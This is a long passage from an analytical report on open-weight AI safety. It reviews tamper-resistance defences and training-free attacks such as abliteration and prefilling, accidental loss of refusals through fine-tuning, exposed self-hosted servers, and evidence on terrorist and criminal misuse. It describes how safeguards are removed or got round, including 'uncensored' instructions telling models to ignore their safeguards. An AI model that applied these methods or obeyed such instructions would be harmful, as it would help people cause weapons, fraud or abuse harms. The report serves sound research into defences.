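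### Attacks that need no training

TAR and SEAM both assume that an attacker will fine-tune the model. SEAM ties harmful and harmless learning together, so that fine-tuning on harmful data also ruins the model's general abilities. But a model usually already contains a good deal of knowledge about harmful subjects, and an attacker may only need to stop it refusing.

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav tried two attacks that require no training, abliteration and prefilling. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "Sure, here are some ideas", and lets the model continue.

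The attacks succeeded on 16% to 96% of harmful requests, depending on the model, the defence and the set of requests. Without an attack, the models complied with fewer than 10% of requests in most cases. Abliteration accounted for nearly all of this success, since prefilling alone succeeded on only 3% to 27% of requests. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, abliteration defeated SEAM on 73% to 96% of requests. TAR resisted better, with abliteration succeeding on 26% of requests in one set and 62% in another. The result for the third set is unclear because the paper gives both 33% and 77%.

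These figures somewhat overstate the attack's success because Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 versions of abliteration on each request and counted a success if any version worked. But when they chose ten versions in advance, they still reached, on average, about 85% of the success rate from trying them all.

They also added simulated abliteration to the training on top of TAR, but abliteration still succeeded on 67% of requests and fine-tuning on 43%. Developers can keep adding defences against known attacks, but an attacker needs only one attack that they left out. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, makes a similar criticism of the whole field: people who self-host a model can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources than fine-tuning requires.

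### Longer simulated attacks

TAR runs new simulated attacks for every update to the model, so it can afford only short ones. In June 2026, a team including researchers at Tsinghua University proposed a cheaper method called Patcher in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). Patcher runs a 300-step attack and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then reuses this change for the next 1,000 updates, each of which aims to reduce

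α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

L is low when the model gives safe answers to harmful requests, and α balances the two terms. The model therefore learns to stay safe both with and without the attack's changes to its weights. This training takes about 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times if the attack and the defence run in parallel.

The main tests used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and a 2,000-step attack. After the attack, the model complied with 56.0% of the harmful requests in one set when it had ordinary safety training, and 18.2% when it was trained with Patcher. However, Patcher's simulated attacks during training used harmful examples from the same collection as the real attack. When the attack drew on a collection absent from Patcher's training, compliance was 71.4% with Patcher and 76.1% without. Patcher also became less effective as the attacker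 used more examples, and simulating attacks much longer than 300 steps brought little further benefit.

TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in these tests, with 91.2% compliance compared to 56.0%. The Patcher team had an interest in beating TAR and may not have tuned it well. But if TAR works only when its inventors set it up, it is not much use to other developers.

### Making harmful fine-tuning slow

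If small changes to a model's weights sharply change its error on the training examples, training at a normal learning rate overshoots and wrecks the model. The attacker then has to make changes so small that the model hardly learns anything.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called SpecDef that creates this sharpness without changing the model's answers. It takes a weight matrix, W, and multiplies its largest singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input, by a large number such as 10,000. It then adds a layer, C, that cancels the change, so that C × W′ = W, where W′ is the altered matrix. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned dangerous biology, training at every learning rate the team tried wrecked the model within about a dozen steps.

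However, the same paper shows how to defeat SpecDef. An attacker who spots the extra layers can multiply C and W′ back together. A developer might find a way to disguise the layers, but Rosati and colleagues also proved a limit on a broad class of methods that work by slowing training. Suppose a network has *n* layers and the largest singular value in any of them is *M*. An attacker can reduce that value to *M*^(1/*k*) by adding at most (*k* − 1)*n* layers. For example, if *M* is 1,000,000, an attacker can reduce it to 10 by giving the model six times as many layers. The defender has to square *M* to make the attacker double *k*, so the attacker's work grows slowly even when *M* is very large.

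The proof relies on standard assumptions about how neural networks behave, and it doesn't rule out defences that work differently. Rosati and colleagues suggest that slowing training could still help prevent accidental misuse. But SpecDef slows harmless fine-tuning too, so a hospital could not easily train a protected model on its own discharge letters.

### Unlearning

Unlearning methods train a finished model to fail at a chosen subject. One of them, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal activity on dangerous text but leaves it unchanged on harmless text.

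These methods work well until someone tampers with the model. A method called ELM lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on WMDP's biology questions from 48% to 20%, which is worse than guessing. But the model can relearn the subject far faster than it first learned it, so much of the knowledge is probably still in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology.

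Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned several defended models until they scored above 60% on the biology questions. The table shows the average number of steps this took at two learning rates.

| Defence | Score before the attack | Steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 | Steps at 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 20 | 10 |
| Unlearning (ELM) | 20% | 23 | 20 |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 26% | 30 | 23 |
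| Circuit breaking | 25% | 23 | 23 |
| TAR | 29% | 66 | 66 |
| Data filtering | 41% | Still below 60% after 510 | 126 |

The three unlearning methods added between 3 and 13 steps to the attack, and TAR added about 50. At a much lower learning rate, TAR withstood all 510 steps, so a developer who tested only that rate would have thought the defence worked.

### Leaving the knowledge out

The data-filtering model in the table comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text without the dangerous biology. They had an AI model list key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Their strict filter removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. A more lenient version sent some flagged documents to a classifier, which put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing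 power used for training, and the team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

Filtering differs in kind from the other defences because it keeps the model from learning the material, while refusal training only makes it unwilling to share what it knows. On the measure Dombrowski and colleagues use, abliteration raises compliance but can't raise accuracy on a subject the model never learned. To raise accuracy, an attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it.

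O'Brien and colleagues tried this with about 300 million tokens of biology text. They report that the filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as earlier defences withstood. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge either.

This is hard to reconcile with the 126 steps in the table. The two teams used different learning rates and probably different versions of the test. O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that a model could guess from the answer choices alone, because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test. A model could improve a lot on the original by learning such tricks, without learning much biology. Rosati and colleagues also had a rival method to promote. Still, their result casts doubt on the 10,000 steps, and somebody should repeat both attacks under the same conditions. Filtering took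 more steps to defeat than circuit breaking in both teams' tests, and more than TAR in Rosati and colleagues' tests.

Users can also supply the missing knowledge themselves, which is a bigger problem. The filtered models answered biology questions well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining fine-tuning with the supplied passages defeated every defence the researchers tried.

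They point out that a person who can look up the passage may not need the model. That is reassuring for simple questions, but less so for a long project in which a model might find, combine and explain hundreds of papers. Casper and colleagues think a model that lacks knowledge of a subject would probably search less well than one that has it, just as human novices search less well than experts, but they know of no direct test of this on large models.

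Filtering can also fail. Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues found one version ineffective on gpt-oss. They suspect that the details of the method matter a great deal, but developers rarely publish how much data they filtered out or how much computing power they used to do it.

### How reliable the claims are

Casper and colleagues compared developers' claims about their defences with the results of outside testing. Developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In outside testing, the best result the researchers know of is resistance to only several hundred training steps, and many defences fail within dozens.

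Part of this gap may come from comparing examples with steps, because each step usually uses several examples. At 16 examples per step, 10,000 examples is 625 steps. But the retests of TAR and unlearning measured training in steps throughout and still found much less resistance than the original papers suggested. The usual reason is that the developers tested too few attacks. An attacker can change the learning rate, the data or the whole method, and needs only one combination that works.

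An attack with many steps can still be cheap. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost $68 to $340 at $2 to $10 per chip-hour. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at about $200. A larger model would cost more to attack, but the post's author knows of no rigorous study of how the number of steps grows with model size.

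The harder part for the attacker may be finding good training material. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models by training them on a collection of papers available only to people who register. A novice might not know which papers to collect, and a model trained on the wrong ones would still lack the knowledge the attacker wants. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is.

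Some defences do better against weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful. A defence called Booster, with settings tuned against this attack, cut the harm score of one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. It had little effect on another model and failed against the full attack. When a company fine-tunes a model for ordinary work and accidentally weakens its refusals, the process is closer to the weak attack, so such defences might help honest users even though they don't stop criminals.

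### Which harms it could cover in the largest models

**Biological and chemical weapons** are the best candidates for data filtering. They require specialised knowledge that most users never need, and a novice who gets wrong answers may fail without knowing why. Public experiments cover mainly biology, so the case for chemistry rests largely on analogy. Filtering would hinder novices much more than experts, who can find the material elsewhere and recognise mistakes.

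It is uncertain whether filtering would work in a model with trillions of parameters. Larger models learn more from fewer examples, so a few documents that slip past the filter might be enough. They may also infer dangerous facts from harmless ones. Casper and colleagues list both as open problems. They also cite evidence that filtering out a whole field of science gives more lasting protection than filtering out a niche topic, but removing a whole field would make the model less useful to honest biologists.

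**Cyberattacks** are much harder to prevent by filtering training data, because attackers and defenders need much the same skills. Filtering out everything useful to an attacker would leave a model poor at coding, one of the main uses of open-weight models. Moonshot has tried a narrower filter with K3.1 Pro. An attacker could try to restore the missing skills by training the model on public material about hacking. This may not be easy, since OpenAI's extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. However, OpenAI was trying to add new ability rather than restore filtered-out skills.

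Tamper resistance offers little protection against fraud, influence campaigns and most planning of violence. No filter can remove the skill of writing fraudulent invoices without also removing the skill of writing genuine ones. The safeguard depends on the model refusing harmful requests, and none of the tested defences reliably preserves those refusals under tampering. The research that Casper and colleagues review suggests that filtering out toxic text doesn't help a model's good behaviour withstand it either.

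Major developers, including Moonshot and OpenAI, filter the training data of open-weight models they release. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several other leading developers mentioned filtering out harmful material, but none gave precise details of what it removed or how it checked the result. The evidence for TAR, SEAM, Patcher and SpecDef comes from models that researchers modified for their experiments, nearly all with 8 billion parameters or fewer. TAR also makes models less capable, which would give developers a strong commercial reason not to use it.

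Developers could at least test how well their models resist tampering before publishing the weights. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported attacking it with harmful fine-tuning before release.

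## What happens to safeguards when an ordinary organisation runs its own model?

A bank, hospital or ministry that hosts its own model usually doesn't want to remove the model's refusals, and it keeps them all if it runs the weights as published. But fine-tuning on ordinary business documents can accidentally weaken refusals, and a badly configured server can let strangers use the model. On the other hand, an employer knows who its users are, while an AI company often doesn't know who its consumers are.

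### Losing refusals by accident

Fine-tuning a model can weaken its safeguards by accident. This has been known since 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a public collection of harmless instructions and answers. They tested each model on 330 harmful requests before and after the training. The share of requests that received the most harmful kind of answer rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Requests about malware and fraud were among those where safety declined most.

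The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's own service, so the problem is not specific to open weights. A bank that would have fine-tuned a closed model anyway does not take on a new risk by running its own model, but it loses a provider that could have tested the fine-tuned model, added safety examples to the training or filtered the answers.

More recent measurements show that the loss is common but varies widely in size. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open-weight models on harmless data from up to five fields and averaged each model's refusal rates over seven sets of harmful requests. The average refusal rate fell in 15 of 16 cases. The table gives the change in percentage points.

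| Model | Mathematics | Coding | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | Not tested | Not tested |

Training on coding data hardly affected Qwen3-4B but removed most of Llama-3.2-3B's refusals, so an organisation can't tell from the subject of its data whether its model is still safe. A single test may also be misleading, because the medical version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 80% of the requests in one set and 22% in another.

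The training method can affect a model's safeguards as much as the training data does. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on only 100 harmless examples. When they adjusted all the weights, the rate of harmful answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. When they used LoRA, which needs less computing power because it trains only a small set of added weights, the rate was 2.4%. With 5,000 examples, the LoRA rate rose to 44.8%, though a Qwen model trained the same way reached only 9.1%.

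The 75.4% is probably close to a worst case for an honest user. The learning rate was 0.00005, and Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, found that a Llama model trained at that rate becomes unsafe early in training and stays that way. They argue that poor settings cause much of the damage blamed on fine-tuning itself. With better settings, such as a lower learning rate and larger batches, they cut unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% without making the model less useful. Fine-tuning on one harmless dataset, ORCA, caused almost no loss of safety.

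The score of Guo and colleagues' model on a test of general knowledge also fell from 69% to 55%, which a company would probably notice before putting the model into service. The LoRA version trained on 5,000 examples is more worrying because it still scored 65% and would have looked fine to anyone who didn't test its refusals.

Accidental damage to safeguards is much milder than damage from deliberate tampering. Hossain and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harm score of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after malicious attacks. Both scores come from searches for the most harmful version of the model, which an honest user would not carry out, so 0.35 overstates the harm for most organisations.

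Results for medical models are mixed. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), the rate of unsafe answers to high-risk medical questions rose from 20.7% to 26.9% in a fine-tuned Qwen model, while a Llama model showed only a small decline. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built on. Three families of medical models were less safe, but another, UltraMedical, was consistently safer.

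The open-weight models in the fine-tuning experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer. A ministry that fine-tunes a model as large as Kimi K3 may get a different result, and these experiments give little indication of which way it would differ.

### Repairing the damage

A small number of safety examples can restore a model's safeguards. After the 100-example training, Guo and colleagues needed ten safety examples to reduce harmful answers to 0%, and after training on 5,000 examples they needed 50. Before this repair, the model could evidently still detect harmful requests. Its internal signal for refusal still formed, but a stronger signal for compliance overrode it.

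Qi and colleagues had less success when they mixed safety examples into the training data. GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on the Alpaca dataset with 500 safety examples added had a harmful rate of 19.7%, well above the original 5.5%. An organisation can also choose its training data more carefully. *DataShield* (2026) scores harmless examples by how far they push the model towards compliance. Models trained on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples were safer than before training.

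Seth and colleagues tried out repairs on a clinical assistant, which they had made by training Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its refusal rate on one set of harmful requests fell from 87% to 57.5%, while its score on medical questions hardly changed. One repair, which selectively adjusts layers using a safer reference model, took about four seconds and raised refusals to 72%. A cruder repair at full strength went badly wrong, cutting refusals to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7%. So the repair needs testing too. (The team's company, Lexsi Labs, sells commercial licences for the repair software, and it ran each comparison only once.)

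General tests can also miss the failures that matter most to a particular organisation. When Seth and colleagues trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate for generally harmful requests fell by only 4 percentage points. On prompts designed to provoke unfair lending, the refusal rate fell from 8% to zero, and the share of answers that cited characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 67% to 96%. Most of the problem therefore existed before the fine-tuning. The percentages are also consistent with a test of only 24 prompts, in which case refusals fell from two to none. Such failures would harm loan applicants even if nobody misused the model on purpose.

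### Servers that strangers can use

Ollama is a free program for running models on one's own hardware. By default it accepts requests only from the same machine, but an operator can open it to the internet by changing one setting. Over 293 days, *Silent Brothers*, a joint investigation by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries that outsiders could reach. A little over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

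Far fewer were continuously available. The researchers saw 36% of the servers only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Reaching a server also doesn't guarantee an answer from its model. Censys' *Ollama Drama* describes a smaller test in which 1,500 of 10,600 public servers responded to a simple question.

It is also unclear how many of these servers belong to organisations. About 56% were on telecom networks, a category that includes home internet providers, so many of the owners may be hobbyists. The researchers could not classify the networks of nearly a fifth of the servers. The scan also doesn't give the share of self-hosted models that are exposed, because a bank with a working firewall would not appear in it. And it covers only Ollama, while many larger operators use other software.

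A stranger who finds one of these servers usually gets a modest model that anyone can download. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, far below the strongest open-weight models. The stranger gains free computing and someone else's internet address to hide behind. The owner may have more to lose, since 48% of the servers advertised models that could use tools, for example to run code or query other systems. If such a model can read internal files, a stranger may be able to get them by asking.

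At least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, had standard "uncensored" instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. This count may miss other servers without safeguards, because the researchers could see only some of the instructions, and a model whose weights had been altered to remove safeguards would not need them.

Criminals look for exposed servers. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, about 970 a day. It linked part of the activity to a marketplace called silver.inc, which resold AI access at discounts of 40% to 60% and took payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal. The marketplace's operators typically tested a server two to eight hours after public scanning activity.

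The 35,000 sessions were attempts on decoy servers that the researchers' company, Pillar Security, had set up, so they don't show how many real organisations lost control of a model. Pillar also sells protection against such attacks. The marketplace offered unauthorised access to more than 30 AI providers, so customers of hosted services face theft too. But a hosted provider can notice strange traffic on a stolen account and close it. On an exposed server, only the owner can notice, and an owner who forgot to require a password may not be checking the logs.

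### What an organisation can add back

Requiring a log-in is the cheapest and most important measure. Cohen and Fogel say it stops opportunistic resellers, and they also recommend limits on the number of requests, alerts for unusual behaviour and regular checks for servers that should not be public. These measures mainly keep outsiders away. To guard against misuse by its own staff, an organisation can record each request under the employee's name and run a separate filter model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, on requests and answers. It can also require fine-tuned models to pass safety tests before internal release. Seth and colleagues' software includes tools for filtering and release checks.

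An organisation's own filter is likely to be weaker than a leading provider's. Anthropic could block the Amazon jailbreak for all its customers at once. A hospital running its own model has to hear about a new jailbreak, find or build a better filter and install it, and it may have no one assigned to do this. It also sees only its own traffic, so it would miss a pattern spread across several organisations.

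None of these studies measures how many self-hosting organisations filter or log their models' use. The scans count servers that strangers can reach, so they provide little evidence about precautions behind a firewall. Regulated companies probably do more than small firms because they must already control access to patient or customer records. But even a security company can be unsure what to do, as Tanium was in August.

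### Employees compared with anonymous users

Someone can often open a consumer account with an AI company by giving little more than an email address, and if the company bans him, he can try again under another name. An employee has a contract and a manager. If she misuses the model, her employer can dismiss her or call the police, and she can't easily come back as someone else.

Seth and colleagues asked their clinical assistant how to take controlled drugs from a dispensing cabinet without leaving a record. After fine-tuning, it repeated a stock sentence about regulations, without helping or refusing. If a nurse asked the same question in a hospital that logs requests to its own model, the question would be evidence against the nurse whatever the model answered. The hospital would not see the question if the nurse asked a consumer chatbot instead, though the chatbot might refuse more reliably.

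This deterrent works only if staff believe that somebody reads the logs. Employers may check the logs more for leaked data and wasted money than for signs that someone is planning a crime. The administrators who run the server may also be able to switch off its filter or delete its records, so self-hosting loosens the limits on them more than on other insiders.

A closed provider's oversight of business customers is also limited. When a hospital's software sends requests through a single account, the provider may not know which employee wrote them. Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider has no stored requests to search for patterns of misuse. Self-hosting therefore removes less monitoring for these organisations than it would for consumers.

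Many business tasks leave hardly any room for misuse. If software feeds invoices to a model and accepts only a category in return, no employee can type a request for malware into it. Instructions hidden in a document can still trick such a system, but the model's refusals rarely matter. An open-ended assistant for all staff leaves more room for misuse, and a chatbot for the public leaves the most. Qi and colleagues give the example of a tutoring company that fine-tunes a model for schoolchildren and assumes that the original safeguards still work. Because these users are not employees, the company may know no more about them than OpenAI would.

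### How large the direct effect is

Switching from a provider to a self-run model probably has very little direct effect on misuse if the system is internal, users log in and the model is unmodified. As an invented example, suppose a ministry's staff send a million requests a year, of which 20 are serious attempts at misuse. If the old provider would have stopped 12 of them and the ministry's own system stops 8, four more get through. When few users mean harm, the number of successful attempts stays low even if the safeguards get considerably worse.

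The result changes if the ministry accidentally exposes its server to the internet. Strangers who seek out free, unmonitored AI are much more likely to mean harm than civil servants are, so a single exposed server could receive more malicious requests in a week than the staff send in a year. Poor security therefore probably contributes more to the direct effect than weakened refusals do. Public chatbots built on fine-tuned models come next, because they combine unknown users with safeguards that the operator may not have tested.

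The largest uncertainty is how much misuse by employees a closed provider stops. The share of its bans that fall on business accounts would be a useful starting point, especially alongside the number of employers that had already noticed the misuse.

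## Do malicious users rely on open-weight models?

When reports name the AI tool that terrorists used, it is nearly always a hosted chatbot, usually a closed one such as ChatGPT. Criminals who write malware or run scams use both closed and open-weight models. Open-weight models matter most for sexual images made without the subject's consent, including images of children. But misuse of a self-hosted model rarely comes to light, so published cases understate it by an unknown amount.

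### The supply of models without refusals

In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR. The report does not say who counted them. It also states that abliterated models outnumber those whose safeguards were removed by other methods, but credits that finding to NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. In September, NCITE (2026) gave a lower figure of more than 5,000 abliterated models, up from none in 2023.

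Some of the growth probably comes from easier tools. One free program lets a user abliterate a model by typing two lines of instructions, and the process can take only a few minutes.

The number of listings overstates the number of different models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, defined as models without proper safeguards. About three-quarters were compressed copies, made to run on cheaper hardware. If the same share of the 6,000 abliterated models are copies, they come from roughly 1,500 originals.

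Downloads are an even worse guide to misuse. The models that Lin and colleagues found had about 180 million downloads in total, but ten models accounted for nearly half of them. Mistral-7B-v0.1 had the most, with 20 million. Mistral had released it without safeguards, so there were none for anyone to remove. Download counts on Hugging Face also don't measure the number of users.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) tested 20 modified models and found that they complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19% for unmodified models. Most of the modified models therefore work as advertised, but the test didn't measure what people ask them. Of the models Lin and colleagues identified, under 4% were advertised for offensive cybersecurity and about 30% for sexual role-play, which is often legal. Security researchers also use models that don't refuse requests, and police may use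 them to simulate attacks.

### Services that sell access

Someone who can't run an uncensored open-weight model themselves can pay a website that does. Lin and colleagues searched for websites advertising uncensored AI and confirmed that 52 of them ran on uncensored open-weight models. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. About 70% charged for access, either by subscription or per request.

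About 71% of these services offered closed models or models with safeguards alongside stripped ones. One role-play service, with more than 14,000 active users, reserved GPT-4 and other more powerful models for customers on its more expensive plans. Some people who seek out uncensored AI are evidently willing to pay extra for a more capable model, even a closed one.

The sample probably overstates the role of open weights because Lin and colleagues started with sites that advertised a lack of censorship. They could identify the models behind only 65 of 188 candidate sites.

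Mainstream inference providers offer almost no uncensored models. In October 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one among the 529 models available on OpenRouter. Most people who want an uncensored model therefore have to run it themselves or use a specialised website.

### Terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism tracks publicly known plots and attacks in which terrorists, other violent extremists or mass killers used AI as an "operational assistant". By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation. AI did not necessarily cause these deaths, since some of the attackers would presumably have killed people without it.

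The published totals don't separate open-weight tools from closed ones. The eleven tools listed outnumber the well-known closed chatbots, so some may well be open-weight. But *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) highlights a case from Tech Against Terrorism's work in which a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025.

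Antonia Juelich's Cambridge University study of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, provides better evidence about which AI tools malicious users choose. She interviewed 27 former members. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek for help with weapons, tactical planning and avoiding detection. Both main factions had set up AI units. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* adds that Islamic State had trained commanders to get around the chatbots' safeguards.

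DeepSeek and Meta have both released open-weight models, but the former members interviewed apparently used the companies' hosted chatbots, where the companies could have closed their accounts. The interviews can cover misuse that providers didn't notice, but former members may misremember or name the brands they know best.

Extremists elsewhere also seem content with hosted services. DW reports that two analysts at Moonshot, which fights online threats and is unrelated to the developer of Kimi, saw extremists sharing prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

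There is much less evidence that terrorists use models stripped of their safeguards. WYSU mentions one person in a pro-Islamic State chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. In this account, he did not name the model or say whether he ran it himself, and he may have been boasting.

One reason could be that attackers don't need a model with its safeguards removed. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, November 2026) reported that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got help planning such attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Attackers who can get that help from a free account have little reason to learn how to run a model themselves.

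### Cybercrime and influence operations

Most of what the public knows about AI in cybercrime comes from companies that run closed models. Anthropic's analysis of 832 banned accounts, for instance, covers only people who used Claude. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that Chinese officials had used ChatGPT in campaigns of disinformation and intimidation, according to the OECD's *Chinese Officials Use ChatGPT for Cross-Border Intimidation and Disinformation Campaigns* (2026). These reports show that serious offenders, including governments with the money to run any open-weight model, still use closed ones, but they don't measure how many others chose an open-weight model.

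On three underground forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to uncensored models, mainly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for the malicious chatbots that other criminals sell. WYSU describes a forum user who wanted AI to make scam calls and asked how to get round a model's safeguards, and another user who recommended the free abliteration program in reply.

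Thirty-two listings is a small number, but one good set of instructions on a forum can serve thousands of readers. The listings don't show whether anyone used the result to commit a crime.

Criminals can use open-weight and closed models together. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites an experiment in which researchers had an uncensored model write basic malware and then refined it with a more capable model that still had its safeguards. The uncensored model handled the part that the other would have refused. In a real attack of this kind, the closed model's provider would see only the later requests, which might look like ordinary programming.

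Operation Bizarre Bazaar found that stolen access to hosted models is also bought and sold. Some criminals therefore use someone else's account to avoid a provider's identity checks while keeping the convenience of a hosted model. For scams, they may not need to avoid refusals.

This evidence isn't enough to estimate the ratio of open-weight to closed-model misuse in cybercrime. Criminals commonly use both kinds of model, so if they lost access to one, they would still have the other, although it might not be as good.

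### Sexual images of real people and of children

Image generators are usually much smaller than the language models that organisations use, and many run on a laptop or phone. A user can also fine-tune an open-weight generator on photographs of a particular person. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that people had used such models to make vast amounts of sexual imagery without the subjects' consent, and that this had caused clear harm in several incidents.

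Some of this misuse happens on hosted tools. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined image tools on Hugging Face's own platform, including some set up by the investigators. It found that 73% of the monitored requests were sexual, and that 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. It also found that 6.7% targeted a minor. If the tool produced the image requested, it would be child sexual abuse material.

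These figures count requests, not finished images, and they come from tools that probably attract people with this purpose. They also don't show what share of all abuse imagery comes from open-weight models. Closed services have produced some of it, and WYSU reports that people have used popular chatbots to make deepfake child sexual abuse material. Still, the evidence that offenders benefit from open weights is stronger here than for terrorism or cybercrime. The models are good enough for the purpose, cheap to run and easy to adapt to a particular victim.

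A platform that hosts these tools could filter requests or remove the worst tools, so publishing the weights isn't the only reason for the harm. A bank that moves its document work to a self-hosted language model has no obvious connection to that harm.

### Why closed models dominate the published cases

The provider of a closed model can search its records for misuse and publish what it finds. DeepSeek can do the same for its hosted chatbot, but not for copies of its models that run on other people's computers. Misuse of those copies becomes known only if the user talks about it, someone reports them, or police examine their computer.

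The effect on the published cases can be large. Let *C* be the number of people who misuse closed models and *S* the number who misuse self-hosted ones. If a share *c* of the closed cases and a share *s* of the self-hosted cases become public, then

published ratio = (*C* / *S*) × (*c* / *s*)

Suppose 1,000 people misuse closed models and 1,000 misuse self-hosted ones, and 10% of the closed-model cases become public but only 1% of the self-hosted cases do. The public would learn of 100 closed-model cases and 10 self-hosted ones, so closed models would look ten times as popular with malicious users even though the two were equally popular.

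Nobody knows *c* or *s*, but they must differ between kinds of evidence. In a provider's report on its own service, *s* is zero by design, so the report can't help estimate the ratio. Terrorism cases often come from arrests and trials, where police may find a conversation on the suspect's device whichever model he used. The bias should therefore be smaller in these cases, but it shouldn't disappear, because a provider can also alert the police or supply records that connect a suspect with a plot.

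NCITE describes the use of downloaded models as untraceable by anyone, including law enforcement. That is true while a conversation is happening, but officers who later seize the computer may find the model's file and saved conversations on it. Careful users can delete these and are harder to catch in the first place, so the people most able to exploit a self-hosted model are probably the least visible.

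In many cases, the AI tool is not identified. *"Tell me how to make a bomb"*, by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, counts at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 that involved generative AI. It opens with the case of a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in August on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police alleged that he might have used AI, but much about the case is still secret.

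TechRound describes a broader set of AI incidents from 2025, most of which also had no named tool. Among the rest, ChatGPT appeared in 35, and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each. The set includes copyright disputes and mental-health cases, so these counts mainly reflect which chatbots are popular and newsworthy. ChatGPT would probably lead any list of misused tools simply because so many people use it.

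There is also some bias toward overreporting. Security companies that sell protection against uncensored AI have a reason to publicise it, and broadcasters have a reason to show a model that agrees to anything. Even so, most of what has been publicised seems to be demonstrations and forum posts. If models with their safeguards removed were already central to terrorist plots, more of them should have turned up in trials by now. This inference is weak because trials come months or years after the plots, and abliteration has only recently become easy.

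Police and courts could improve the evidence cheaply by recording which model a suspect used, who ran it and whether anyone had altered it.

### Measuring marginal risk

Even a complete count of cases would not show how much harm open-weight models add, since an offender who used one might have done the same harm with another tool. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for working this out. A lone, untrained attacker who plans a bombing with an abliterated model on his own computer can serve as an example.

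1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The attacker here has a good computer and little money. He wants help with choosing a target, building a device and avoiding detection.
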